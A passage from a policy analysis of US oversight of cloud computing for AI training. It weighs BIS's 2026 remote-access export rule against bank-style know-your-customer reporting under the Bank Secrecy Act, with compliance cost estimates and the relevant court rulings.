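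WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and compares it with the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era rule on chip exports that the new rule repeals. The Diffusion Rule let exporters send a customer up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). But that limit counted all the chips shipped to a customer, while the new threshold counts only the computing power that a data centre supplies to restricted companies, so a large data centre with no such customers can stay below it.

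### How the customer checks work

Suppose a data centre in Chile orders 2,000 H100 chips from an American supplier. The supplier must ask whether any of the centre's customers are restricted companies, so the centre has to check them. The summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says these checks should cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries. The summary gives no minimum share, whereas a bank can ignore an owner with less than 25%. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the supplier should also obtain and keep records of the centre's checks.

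One customer, a company in Singapore, plans to rent 1,000 of the chips, enough to pass the threshold. It has no Chinese owners, but the rule also covers a customer that trains or provides models for a restricted company. The customer will not tell the data centre whose models it intends to train. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and data centres may therefore need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to the information.

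Suppose the data centre tells the supplier that it cannot find out who will use the chips. Export law already defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and the new rule goes further. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a refusal or inability to provide enough information is a warning sign, and that the law presumes the supplier knew of the restricted use unless it resolves that warning sign. The supplier can press for an answer, apply for a licence or cancel the sale. If it ships the chips anyway, it cannot easily defend itself by saying that it did not know who would use them.

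The presumption gives everyone in the chain a reason to answer questions. It is less useful against a customer that lies. The supplier in this example has never met the data centre's customer and depends on what the data centre has learned from that customer.

The rule also applies after delivery. If a foreign data centre starts using its chips to provide computing power above the threshold to restricted companies, it needs its own licence, even if another company imported the chips. Centres that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain one.

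To stop customers from splitting their use among sites, BIS counts data centres together if they share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". A restricted company that used 400 H100s at each of two linked sites would pass the threshold, with a total of 800. If it rented the same number of chips from two unrelated companies and ran separate projects on them, it would probably stay below it. A bank would have similar difficulty with a customer who splits deposits between it and a competitor.

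These checks produce far fewer reports than banks send to FinCEN. Suppliers and data centres keep records, and BIS mainly learns about a customer when someone applies for a licence or when BIS investigates. Suppliers must, however, report any data centre that relies on the rule's exemption for systems that only recommend products or content. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. Suppliers must file monthly reports on chips that go to American-owned companies in those countries under an exemption. But BIS will not get a general list of large compute customers, which was one of the main aims of Egan and Heim's scheme.

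The rule also appears to leave out data centres in the United States, because it requires a licence only when chips are exported or transferred abroad. The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal were meant to identify customers such as a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

### Doubts about BIS's authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce power over exports of goods, software and technology. A cloud company that rents out computing power keeps the chips and sends the customer only the results, and BIS used to advise in its guidance that this service was outside its export regulations. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cover remote access through the cloud. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on November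 18, 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

BIS now describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", according to the rule's text as quoted by The Vanguard USA. It also maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals. WilmerHale gives the example of a restricted company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS says companies that broke the earlier rule should report themselves, which will surprise firms that relied on the old guidance.

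BIS's argument is reasonable for new exports, because the licence applies to a physical shipment and export controls have long depended on what the buyer will do with the goods. The argument is harder to make for chips already in a foreign data centre. BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips stay in the same rack with the same owner. WilmerHale also notes that the rule requires some existing data centres to get a licence without identifying which prohibition the licence would lift. A court could uphold the rule for new exports and reject it for chips already abroad.

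### What the Treasury's part in the rule shows

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and security policy. The rule's introduction does the same, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. This is unusual for an export control rule, and WilmerHale takes it as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

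The statement is evidence that the Treasury is willing to shape policy on compute and had, or could get, enough expertise to help write a technical rule. The department also has some familiarity with the subject from running the restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, which grew out of an August 2023 executive order.

However, BIS did not say that FinCEN took part, and the Treasury has many other offices. The rule amends Commerce's export regulations under Commerce's legal powers, not the Bank Secrecy Act, and licence applications go to BIS. The Treasury's role in drafting it therefore gives FinCEN no legal power over cloud companies, and is little evidence that FinCEN could examine a data centre or understand a report about one.

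### Why Commerce, and the objections

The best argument for Commerce is that it can act on what it learns. FinCEN could pass a provider's report about a customer to investigators, but it could not decide whether the customer should have the chips. At Commerce, BIS can refuse a licence, attach conditions to one or put a company on the Entity List. It already has technical metrics such as total processing performance (TPP), and staff who classify chips and assess what a buyer could do with them. NIST, another Commerce agency, has experience in testing AI systems.

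Combining the checks with export licensing would also save companies some work. A provider that identifies a customer's owners for a bank-style report needs the same information to comply with the November 2026 rule. Two agencies might define ownership differently, as BIS and FinCEN now do, and providers would then have to check the same customer twice.

One objection is that BIS may be too small for the job. Congress gave it about $191 million for 2023 to control exports of everything from aircraft parts to software, and in 2024 it had only about a dozen officers stationed abroad to check where goods ended up. The new rule also requires it to handle licence applications from data centres in many countries, read monthly reports and look for linked sites, all of which may require visits or cooperation from foreign governments.

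FinCEN is no larger, though. Its 2023 budget was $190 million, according to Egan and Heim's paper, and it relies on banking regulators for most examinations. Either agency would need more money and new technical staff. Egan and Heim propose a separate unit that would cover only a handful of very large customers. That would make the job manageable at first, but as training runs got bigger, the unit would have to keep growing or keep raising its threshold. The BIS rule's much lower threshold doesn't limit the workload in this way.

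Commerce also has a duty to promote American business, which may make it reluctant to restrict large customers. BIS's announcement of the November rule mentions both its commitment to spreading American technology around the world and the need to protect that technology. If WilmerHale is right about the disagreement, the pressure for the rule came from outside Commerce. But the episode also shows that the White House and other departments can push Commerce to act without the whole system being moved to the Treasury.

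The objection that Commerce concentrates on foreign customers is harder to answer. The 2021 order, the 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule all concern foreigners, but banks must identify and monitor their American customers too. If an American company trained a model that helps people build biological weapons, none of these measures would require its cloud provider to report it. The restriction comes partly from the law, because export controls and emergency powers over foreign threats are a poor basis for monitoring an American company that rents chips in the United States.

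Egan and Heim's scheme would cover American customers, so giving the job to Commerce need not leave them out. To find its foreign customers, a provider also has to check some information about its American ones. For the invented Harrow Lane Research, the 2024 proposal would have required the provider to find out whether any beneficial owner was foreign. But because Harrow Lane has five equal shareholders, the provider might have had to check only the manager.

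Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on themselves, which showed one way to reach American companies. A later president could try this again, but a successor could revoke the new order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's. A lasting duty on cloud companies to identify and report their American customers would probably need an act of Congress, which could put either Commerce or FinCEN in charge of it.

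## The case against bank-style reporting by cloud providers

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business association whose members include global cloud companies, opposed the customer checks that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. It asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order on which the proposal was based (Voci 2024). The Chamber objected to the duties themselves, so most of its arguments would apply equally if FinCEN were in charge.

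### Identity checks and hackers

Voci argues that identity checks would do little to stop the foreign hackers that the 2021 order targeted. Hackers lie about who they are, pay with prepaid cards and hide their location. Some use stolen passwords to take over the account of a real American customer whose identity the provider has already verified. Hackers also move quickly. Voci cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to get from the first computer they broke into to others on the network, and that the fastest took two minutes.

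Voci would rather have providers follow agreed security practices, such as running intrusion-detection software and keeping better logs. Under Commerce's proposal, a provider with an approved programme against abuse could already get an exemption from the identity checks. The Chamber wanted clear standards for this exemption, written reasons for any refusal and a right of appeal.

This is a good argument against relying on identity checks to stop hacking, but training a large AI model is different. It takes thousands of chips for weeks, which gives the provider time to question the customer, while a hacker may need only a few servers for an hour. Security software is also designed to detect attacks, and a training run by a sanctioned company's front firm may look the same as anyone else's, so the customer's identity may be the provider's only clue.

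The Chamber partly accepted this distinction. It asked Commerce to write a separate rule for AI training and suggested a narrower report. A provider would report a customer from a country of concern if the customer used a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ operations, on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as three months. The report would give only the amount of compute and the type of infrastructure, because providers normally have no direct knowledge of a customer's training methods or security. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, would not count.

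The time limit excludes customers who slowly build up a large total through ordinary work, but it also lets a customer stay under the threshold by spreading a large job over more than three months. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 31,000 chips perform about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, just under the threshold of 10²⁶. In 100 days they perform 1.07 × 10²⁶, but they never exceed the threshold within any three-month period.

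The Chamber partly agrees with Egan and Heim about large training runs, since it would also use a compute threshold. Egan and Heim would go further by including American customers and checking who owns them. Microsoft had proposed in 2023 that providers should know their customers, so the industry was not united against such checks.

The Blockchain Association (2024), which represents nearly 100 digital-asset companies, made a narrower request, asking Commerce to confirm that people who help run a blockchain, a shared ledger with no central operator, do not count as cloud providers. These people have no customer accounts to check, and linking names to a public ledger would expose people's entire transaction histories. The exemption would probably matter little for the largest AI models, which developers usually train in data centres that have an operator.

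### Privacy and customers abroad

Voci also rejects the comparison with banks. Countries have agreed on international standards for identifying bank customers, so a customer who leaves an American bank will face similar checks elsewhere. Cloud computing has no such standards, and foreign providers generally do not verify identity, so a customer who dislikes the checks can switch to a foreign provider.

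The Chamber was especially worried about Europe, where regulators already scrutinise American cloud companies because US agencies might access Europeans' data. It feared that the new checks would strengthen the case for European rules that keep data in the EU and exclude American providers. It also warned that Chinese providers were selling below cost in emerging markets to win customers.

Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts raised similar concerns with President Emmanuel Macron. The experts said the American plans raised privacy and trade-secret problems and could slow other countries' AI development. Allison and Triolo suggest that this view may partly reflect the influence of Mistral AI, a French developer, so the objection may be partly commercial.

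Neither source estimates how many customers would leave. The risk is probably smaller for large training runs than for ordinary cloud services, because fewer providers can supply thousands of advanced chips. The November 2026 BIS rule has also weakened the Chamber's argument. A customer who moves from Virginia to a data centre in Malaysia may now have to answer questions there too, if the centre's operator wants to keep importing American chips. But those checks are meant to find companies with ties to China and other restricted countries, so a French developer could still avoid reporting to the US government by moving to a French provider.

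Allison and Triolo propose an international system in which developers report to their own governments, which share some of the information. Cloud companies would only confirm that a customer had reported. This would address much of the European objection, but it would take years of diplomacy, and Allison and Triolo consider bringing in China a major challenge.

Privacy is also a domestic concern. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, warned that a 2020 plan to collect details on smaller payments would expose more ordinary transactions to "warrantless financial surveillance", according to The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026). A report on a company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on AI training reveals little about any private person, but identity checks on every cloud customer would leave providers holding the personal details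 of anyone who rents a single server. Voci also doubts that a federal law on the privacy of customer records allows providers to make the AI reports.

### What the duties cost banks

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the 2018 compliance costs of 11 banks and credit unions in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). It counted staff time, software and outside contractors, but not office space or fines. GAO chose institutions that differed in size, location and other respects, and warns that the results do not represent all banks. The table's share of operating expenses comes from ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Estimates Bank Costs for AML/BSA Compliance* (2020).

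| Cost of complying with the BSA | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the year | $14,000 | $21 million |
| Share of operating expenses | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Checks on one new account | $5 | $44 |
| One currency transaction report (CTR) | $3 | $12 |
| One suspicious-activity report (SAR) | $309 | $17,773 |

Compliance was most burdensome for small institutions relative to their operating expenses. The three smallest spent about 2% of those expenses on compliance, while the three largest spent about 0.6%. New rules also had start-up costs. One very large bank spent an estimated $3.7 million preparing for the 2016 rule on beneficial owners, while a credit union with a single new company account spent less than $100.

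SAR costs vary so widely because some cases are much harder than others. The bank with the highest cost filed only two SARs, both about possible fraud against older customers, and each took around 80 hours. The bank with the lowest cost mostly reported customers who had split up cash deposits, which took less than two hours a case.

On average, monitoring and investigation made up 83% of the cost of suspicious-activity reporting, while completing and filing the forms made up only 7%. One bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 and filed nine SARs, so most of its work was on activity it never reported.

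Egan and Heim's figure of $40.7 billion for 2022 is not comparable with GAO's. It covers financial crime compliance in general at all US financial institutions, whereas GAO left out some of that work, such as sanctions checks. GAO's sample of 11 also cannot be scaled up to test the $40.7 billion figure.

### What they might cost cloud providers

Commerce acknowledged in 2024 that its proposal would impose compliance costs on at least some providers, according to MeriTalk. GAO's figures allow a rough estimate of those costs, though checking a cloud customer may cost more or less than checking a bank customer.

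The first case is a rule that covers every IaaS customer. Allison and Triolo write that millions of companies use the large cloud providers. If providers had to check 5 million business accounts, the initial checks would cost:

5,000,000 × $5 = $25 million

5,000,000 × $44 = $220 million

The higher figure is more plausible, because GAO found that business accounts took more than an hour of staff time, about twice as long as personal ones. Customer checks made up 29% of the banks' total compliance costs on average. If that share held for cloud providers, $220 million in checks would imply total compliance costs of about $760 million. That is roughly 0.4% of the $180 billion IaaS market in 2024, and the real total could be higher because the $44 figure excludes later monitoring.

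Large providers could afford bank-style reporting, but small ones might struggle. Commerce defined IaaS so broadly that it might include services that only route internet traffic or look up web addresses, and Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* expected the definition to cover smaller companies. The Chamber warned that these companies would need new compliance teams and asked for lighter duties based on size and risk. If small providers had lighter duties, though, customers who want to avoid checks would know which providers to use.

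The second case covers only customers above a high compute threshold. Suppose there are 20, and the provider spends as much on each as the most expensive SAR in GAO's sample:

20 × $17,773 ≈ $355,000

Even at ten times that amount, the industry's total would be under $4 million, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of training GPT-4. Providers would also need written procedures and independent tests. These cost the two largest banks in the sample between $800,000 and $900,000 each, which would be a negligible sum for Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

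Egan and Heim's reply that a high threshold affects few firms is convincing on the cost of full checks, but less so on the cost of catching people who avoid them. Suppose a developer needs 4,000 chips and sets up ten companies that rent 400 each. None of them reaches the threshold, and the provider can't tell that they belong together unless it knows who owns ten fairly ordinary customers. Egan and Heim wanted light checks on all cloud customers for this sort of reason, but those checks bring back part of the cost that a high threshold avoids. A compromise would be to start the light checks at, say, 100 chips, which would exclude most small businesses but still include these ten companies.

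A threshold also limits automatic reports more than reports of suspicious activity. GAO cites a FinCEN analysis which found that doubling the dollar thresholds for both would have reduced the CTRs banks filed in 2018 by 65%, but the SARs by only 21%. If providers had to report suspicious customers of any size, they would have to monitor every customer, however high the threshold for automatic reports.

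### Lawful customers who cost too much to check

Some banks avoid the cost of checking risky customers by refusing to serve them, a practice called de-risking. The customer may have done nothing wrong, but the account doesn't earn enough to pay for the monitoring.

Of the 11 institutions in GAO's study, all but the largest limited their services in some way to reduce compliance costs. At least six refused accounts to money services businesses, such as cheque-cashing shops and money transmitters. One small bank decided not to open a branch near a college because monitoring the many international students would add cost and risk. A credit union instead charged money services businesses a monthly fee.

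The problem is more visible near the Mexican border, where cash and cross-border payments are common. GAO found that bank branches there filed, on average, two and a half times as many SARs in 2016 as branches in other high-risk counties. An estimated 80% of banks in the region closed accounts over BSA concerns, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Urges Regulators to Review Effects of BSA/AML Regulations* (2018). That figure counts banks that closed any accounts, so it doesn't show what share of customers lost one, and some of those customers may have been laundering money.

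Banks may become more cautious when they are unsure what examiners expect. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) reports that some examiners were themselves unsure how much checking to require for money transmitters.

If the checks covered every compute customer, small foreign customers would be the most at risk of losing service. A provider would have little reason to spend $44 checking a student in Nigeria who spends $60 a year on a server. It might stop accepting customers from some countries altogether, and Voci's own proposal to exempt allies could encourage this.

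With a high threshold, cost would rarely be the reason. Harrow Lane Research, the invented company with a $17 million order, would still be a profitable customer if the provider spent $18,000 on checking it. The provider might nevertheless refuse because it feared a penalty. The customers most exposed would be:

- Companies that rent compute and then re-rent it, since the provider has to worry about their customers too. They resemble the money transmitters that many banks avoid.
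- Start-ups and university groups with founders, staff or funding from a country of concern.
- Customers who use confidential computing for a good reason, such as protecting medical records, and so cannot easily show what they are doing.

The government-written profiles in Egan and Heim's plan would reduce the guesswork, but a vague sign such as "significant ties" to a country could add to it. A provider might find it safer to refuse every customer with a Chinese-born founder than to decide which ties are significant. Clear criteria and a way for refused customers to appeal would help. Banks are a poor model for appeals because they cannot tell a customer about a SAR.

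### Looser rules for banks

Opponents can also ask why cloud companies should take on duties that the Treasury is relaxing for banks. On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed to make permanent its relief from repeated checks on a company's owners. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) supports this change because collecting the same information again has little value and annoys customers. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) says the proposal would also let a bank get ownership details from a third party if the customer certified them. When an update was due, the customer could confirm orally that nothing had changed.

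The proposal would also create some new burdens for banks. Crowell & Moring note that banks could no longer identify an owner by the taxpayer number that the tax authorities issue to people who cannot get a Social Security number. Banks could also ask about an owner's immigration status when other signs of risk justified it, and might then face discrimination claims. National Law Review points out that the basic duties remain, so defenders of the banking model can fairly say that FinCEN is cutting repetition and keeping the checks that matter. They can also point to FinCEN's April 2026 proposal to direct more resources towards higher-risk customers.

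Another objection is that records of who rents AI chips, and why, could later be used for purposes nobody mentioned when the checks began. Congress passed the BSA to help investigate financial crime, and the government now wants banks' customer checks to serve immigration policy as well.

FinCEN's November 6 withdrawal of its cross-border plan is only limited evidence against bank-style reporting. The plan would have lowered the threshold for collecting details on international payments from $3,000 to $250. An industry group called the change an undue burden, but FinCEN's stated reasons, as reported by The Block, were that the proposal was more than five years old, the cryptocurrency industry had changed and more public comment would help. The existing $3,000 rule stays in force.

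Opponents have stronger support in FinCEN's October withdrawal of a proposed rule on cryptocurrency "mixing", which makes it harder to trace where money came from. The 2023 proposal would have required banks and other firms to report transactions involving mixing. FinCEN dropped it, citing commenters' concerns that it would impose a large reporting burden and discourage lawful activity, according to The Block's *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule* (2026). On the same day, FinCEN withdrew a 2020 proposal on cryptocurrency that people hold without a bank or exchange. National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* interprets the two withdrawals as a move away from reporting rules aimed at particular technologies.

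Like the mixing proposal, a compute rule would target a particular technology, and most of the activity it covered would be lawful. But the mixing proposal had no minimum amount, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, complained that firms would have to report ordinary transactions in bulk. A compute rule would avoid that problem if it set a high threshold, but not if it covered every cloud customer. The Treasury also remains willing to support some new controls. The month it dropped the cross-border plan, BIS issued the rule on foreign data centres that the Treasury had helped to write.

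## Whether the Treasury could cover cloud providers without a new law

The Bank Secrecy Act lets the Treasury add some kinds of business by regulation, so it might be able to cover cloud providers without a new law. But it would need authority both to treat a provider as a "financial institution" and to require each report it wanted. It has a weak argument for the first and almost none for requiring reports on large but lawful training runs.

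### The list and its catch-all clauses

The February 2026 copy of the U.S. Code's *§ 5312. Definitions and application* defines "financial institution" with a list of 26 entries, lettered (A) to (Z). Many are what anyone would expect, such as banks, stockbrokers and insurers. Others are less obvious, including pawnbrokers, travel agencies, telegraph companies, car dealers and the Postal Service. No entry mentions computing, so a cloud provider could come in only through one of the two catch-all clauses at the end:

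- Clause (Y), on similar activities, covers a business if the Treasury determines by regulation that its activity is "similar to, related to, or a substitute for" one that a listed business is authorised to engage in.
- Clause (Z), on cash, covers any other business that the Treasury designates because its cash transactions are highly useful "in criminal, tax, or regulatory matters".

These letters will become (Z) and (AA) once final Treasury rules on antiquities dealers take effect, because Congress has reserved (Y) for those dealers.

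The cash clause is no help to the Treasury, because cloud companies take hardly any cash.

The similar-activities clause is more promising if a court reads it literally. It requires only that some listed business may engage in the activity, not that the activity be financial. Federal banking rules allow national banks to sell spare computing capacity, so the Treasury could argue that a cloud company's main business is something banks may also do. It could also argue that cloud companies carry other people's data, as telegraph companies, another listed business, do.

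This reasoning has no obvious limit. Banks are also allowed to rent out their spare office space, but few people would conclude that the Treasury can regulate every commercial landlord as a financial institution. A court would probably look for what the listed businesses have in common. Unlike a company that rents out chips, most of them hold, lend or move money, or sell things that store a lot of value, such as jewels and cars.

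Some cloud rentals are closer to finance, and they would justify rules for cryptocurrency mining or for trading in compute credits. A thief could rent machines with stolen cryptocurrency and use them to mine new coins that have no link to the theft. A market in which people used compute credits as money might also fall under the existing entries, since Congress extended several of them in 2021 to "value that substitutes for currency". Neither argument applies to an AI developer that pays its cloud bill by bank transfer, because it is not mining cryptocurrency or trading credits.

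The Act's stated purposes give the Treasury a little more support. The U.S. Code's *§5311. Declaration of purpose* includes obtaining records that are highly useful in criminal, tax or regulatory investigations, or in intelligence work against terrorism. Reports on a front company that rents chips for a sanctioned buyer, or on terrorists who train a model to help design a pathogen, would be useful in this way. Other purposes concern money laundering, terrorist finance, tax evasion and fraud. None of them covers the risk that a lawful company builds a model it cannot control. A statement of purpose gives the Treasury no power by itself, though a court may use it to interpret the powers that the Act grants elsewhere.

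### How other businesses came under the Act

| Business | How the Act came to cover it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Casinos | Treasury rule in 1985; Congress added them to the list in 1994 | In force |
| Virtual-currency exchangers | FinCEN guidance in 2013, under an existing rule; Congress confirmed the wording in 2021 | In force |
| Antiquities dealers | Act of Congress in January 2021 | Still waiting for Treasury rules in February 2026 |
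| Investment advisers | Treasury rule in 2024 | Delayed until January 2028 |
| Real-estate closings | Congress added them to the list in 1988; Treasury rule in 2024 | A court struck down the rule in March 2026; FinCEN has appealed |
| Stablecoin issuers | Act of Congress in July 2025 | Takes effect by January 18, 2027 |

Casinos are the best precedent for acting without Congress. The Treasury used an earlier version of the similar-activities clause to cover them nine years before Congress added them to the Act's list of financial institutions. But a casino keeps money on deposit for its customers, lends to them and cashes their cheques, so it plainly resembles a bank.

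FinCEN's regulations already covered anyone who transmitted value that substitutes for currency, and FinCEN explained in its 2013 guidance that this included businesses that exchange virtual currency for customers. It therefore did not need a catch-all clause for virtual currency. Cloud providers do not similarly fit into an existing category.

Investment advisers are not on the statutory list either. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Hits Pause* explains that the 2024 rule added them to the regulatory definition of "financial institution", and that FinCEN relied on the similar-activities clause to do so. Advisers manage their clients' money, so the clause fits them much better than it would fit a cloud company. FinCEN (2025) then postponed the rule, which also delays any court test of that reading.

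Stablecoin issuers sell digital coins meant to keep a steady value. Congress chose to treat them as financial institutions in the GENIUS Act of 2025, even though FinCEN could already regard many of them as money transmitters. In every case where the Treasury acted first, the business handled money, or something people used as money, for its customers.

### The real-estate rule in court

Even when a type of business is on the statute's list of financial institutions, a court may strike down FinCEN's rule for it. Congress added "persons involved in real estate closings and settlements" in 1988, and in 2024 FinCEN told them to report almost every transfer of a home to a company or trust when no regulated lender was involved. It expected 800,000 to 850,000 reports a year, at a cost of $428 million to $690 million in the first year. Reporting began on March 1, 2026, according to ALTA's *FinCEN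 Appeals Ruling Against Residential Real Estate Rule in Texas*. On March 19, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the rule in *Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent* (2026).

FinCEN had relied mainly on section 5318(g)(1), which lets the Treasury require financial institutions to report a "suspicious transaction" relevant to a possible violation of a law or regulation. It argued that these purchases were suspicious as a class. As evidence, it cited prosecutions and its earlier local reporting orders, under which about 42% of the purchases reported involved buyers who were already the subject of a SAR.

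The Texas judge was not persuaded. The local orders covered only purchases above a set price in areas FinCEN had picked, and banks may file too many suspicious activity reports out of caution. Investors also have ordinary reasons to buy through a company, such as tax planning. The judge accepted that a reporting rule may catch some legitimate transactions, but wrote that nearly every kind of transaction would count as suspicious if misuse by some buyers were enough to make a whole class suspicious.

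FinCEN's fallback argument relied on section 5318(a)(2), under which the Treasury may require businesses to "maintain appropriate procedures, including the collection and reporting of certain information". The judge compared this with a shop that "serves ice cream, including chocolate and strawberry", which people take to mean chocolate ice cream and strawberry ice cream. He read the section the same way, as covering procedures for reporting but giving the Treasury no power to demand new reports.

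A month earlier, in *Fidelity National Financial, Inc. v. Bessent* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had upheld the same rule. The court interpreted the procedures that the Treasury may require to include reporting, so section 5318(a)(2) authorised the rule on its own. It also noted that Congress had told the Treasury to simplify the filing of certain "categories of reports", which would be odd if somebody had to judge every transaction individually.

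In June, Holland & Knight (2026) counted four lawsuits over the rule. Two courts had upheld it, the Texas court had rejected it, and the fourth case was on hold. The Texas ruling still ended the rule nationwide, because federal courts in that region normally set aside an unlawful regulation for everyone. FinCEN appealed on May 11, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule* (2026). Opponents of a compute rule could also sue in several places and would need to win in only one.

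### What the rulings mean for a compute rule

Courts used to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Texas court cited the decision when it refused to defer to FinCEN. The Florida court read the text for itself and ruled in FinCEN's favour, so a broad rule can still survive. But an agency can no longer win just because its reading is plausible, and the Treasury's argument that a cloud company is a financial institution is probably no more than plausible.

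The Treasury could point out that the similar-activities clause lets the Secretary determine which activities qualify, and that under *Loper Bright* Congress may give an agency this kind of discretion. A court might therefore respect the Treasury's judgment that a new payment business resembles a money transmitter. But it would still decide for itself how broadly "related to" can be read, and cloud computing would test the outer limit of that phrase.

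Even if cloud providers counted as financial institutions, the Treasury would find an automatic report on every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP the hardest to justify under the present Act, although it is the report providers could prepare most easily from their billing records. Section 5313, which authorizes currency transaction reports, would not support it because that section covers payments in currency and other monetary instruments, not the amount of computing a customer uses. Under the Texas ruling, the Treasury would have to show that large training runs as a class tend to arouse a belief that something is wrong. FinCEN failed to show this for home purchases even with a record of prosecutions. It would have much weaker evidence about training runs, since most of the customers would be well-known developers doing what they say they are doing.

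The Florida ruling helps the Treasury because section 5318(a)(2) applies to "nonfinancial trades or businesses" as well as to financial institutions. If the section is an independent source of reporting power, the Treasury might be able to demand reports from cloud companies without classifying them as financial institutions. The reports would have to help enforce the Act or guard against money laundering, terrorist financing "or other forms of illicit finance". A rule about who pays for very large orders, and from which accounts, might pass that test, but one about FLOP or safety testing would have little to do with finance.

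Opponents would also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance. The Florida court doubted that the doctrine applied to the real-estate rule, whose cost of about $550 million a year was far less than the $200 billion or more at stake in an earlier case about power stations. The cost of compute reporting would probably also be small by this standard, even at the rough estimate of $760 million for checks on every cloud customer. Political importance is a bigger risk, because the Florida court noted that the Treasury had long required financial reports, but the Treasury has never used the Act to oversee the development of a technology.

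A temporary order would be quicker than a rule. The Act allows the Treasury to order firms in a chosen area to report transactions for up to 180 days at a time, and it can renew the order. But in July 2026 a federal appeals court kept in place a block on an order that required money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Blocks FinCEN’s Border Geographic Targeting Order* (2026) explains that the court saw the order as in effect a general rule, because it applied to every such business in the area and named none. FinCEN had also skipped public comment and apparently ignored the cost. An order to three or four named cloud companies, based on findings about each, might avoid being treated as a general rule, but it would be a fragile basis for a permanent system.

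The Treasury's own policy also discourages a broad reading of the Bank Secrecy Act. According to Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance* (2026), Deputy Secretary Michael Faulkender set out four principles for reforming the Act in June 2025, including that regulation should derive from a clear statutory mandate.

### A dangerous training run that breaks no law

If cloud providers came under the Act, they could report many of the customers who worry export-control officials. Like banks, they would need only to suspect a violation. A company that rents chips for someone on a sanctions list may be breaking sanctions law. A customer who uses rented servers to break into a hospital's network may be committing a computer crime. A Chinese company that rents restricted chips through a foreign front may be part of an export violation, although BIS's authority over remote access is in dispute.

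Suppose an established American company rents 50,000 chips from a cloud provider and says it is training a model to design viruses. It pays from an account with no sign of crime and has done no safety testing. The provider's engineers are alarmed, but no law forbids the training run. Section 5318(g)(1) gives the Treasury no clear power to require a SAR, because the transaction is not relevant to a possible violation of any law or regulation. If the provider reported the customer voluntarily, the Act might not protect it from a lawsuit, because the protection for voluntary reports is also limited to possible violations of law.

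A bank must also report a transaction that is out of character and has no reasonable explanation, but the virus company has explained its order truthfully. The hypothetical Harrow Lane Research, which claimed to be a property consultancy and would not name its investors, is easier to report, even if its model turns out to be harmless, because concealment is a sign of possible crime. Reporting under the present wording would therefore tend to catch secretive customers and miss reckless ones who are open about their plans. If Congress made it an offence to train a model like the virus company's without a licence or a safety test, that company's order could become reportable without any change to the SAR provision.

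Even a report that fits the Bank Secrecy Act could conflict with privacy law, which may treat cloud records differently from bank records. The Supreme Court upheld the Act's reporting rules against a Fourth Amendment challenge in 1974, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida relied on that decision in the real-estate case. A report of a customer's name and chip-hours might survive a similar challenge, but a demand for the contents of the customer's servers would be far more intrusive, and in 2018 the Court generally required a warrant for the location records that phone companies hold. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is a more immediate obstacle. It bars companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public from knowingly giving customer records to the government, with exceptions such as a subpoena or the customer's consent. The privacy law for banks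 allows reports under the Bank Secrecy Act, but the 1986 law has no such exception for cloud providers, and the Treasury probably could not create one by regulation.

### What Congress would have to change

The smallest workable amendment would start with a new entry in section 5312(a)(2), such as "a person engaged in the business of supplying reportable computing to others". The Treasury would then not have to argue that chips resemble money. If Congress defined "reportable computing" narrowly, the entry would also exclude small web-hosting firms. Financial institutions have other duties under the Act, such as running programmes against money laundering, so the amendment should specify which of these duties apply to cloud providers. Covering companies that train models in their own data centres would require different wording, because they don't supply computing to others.

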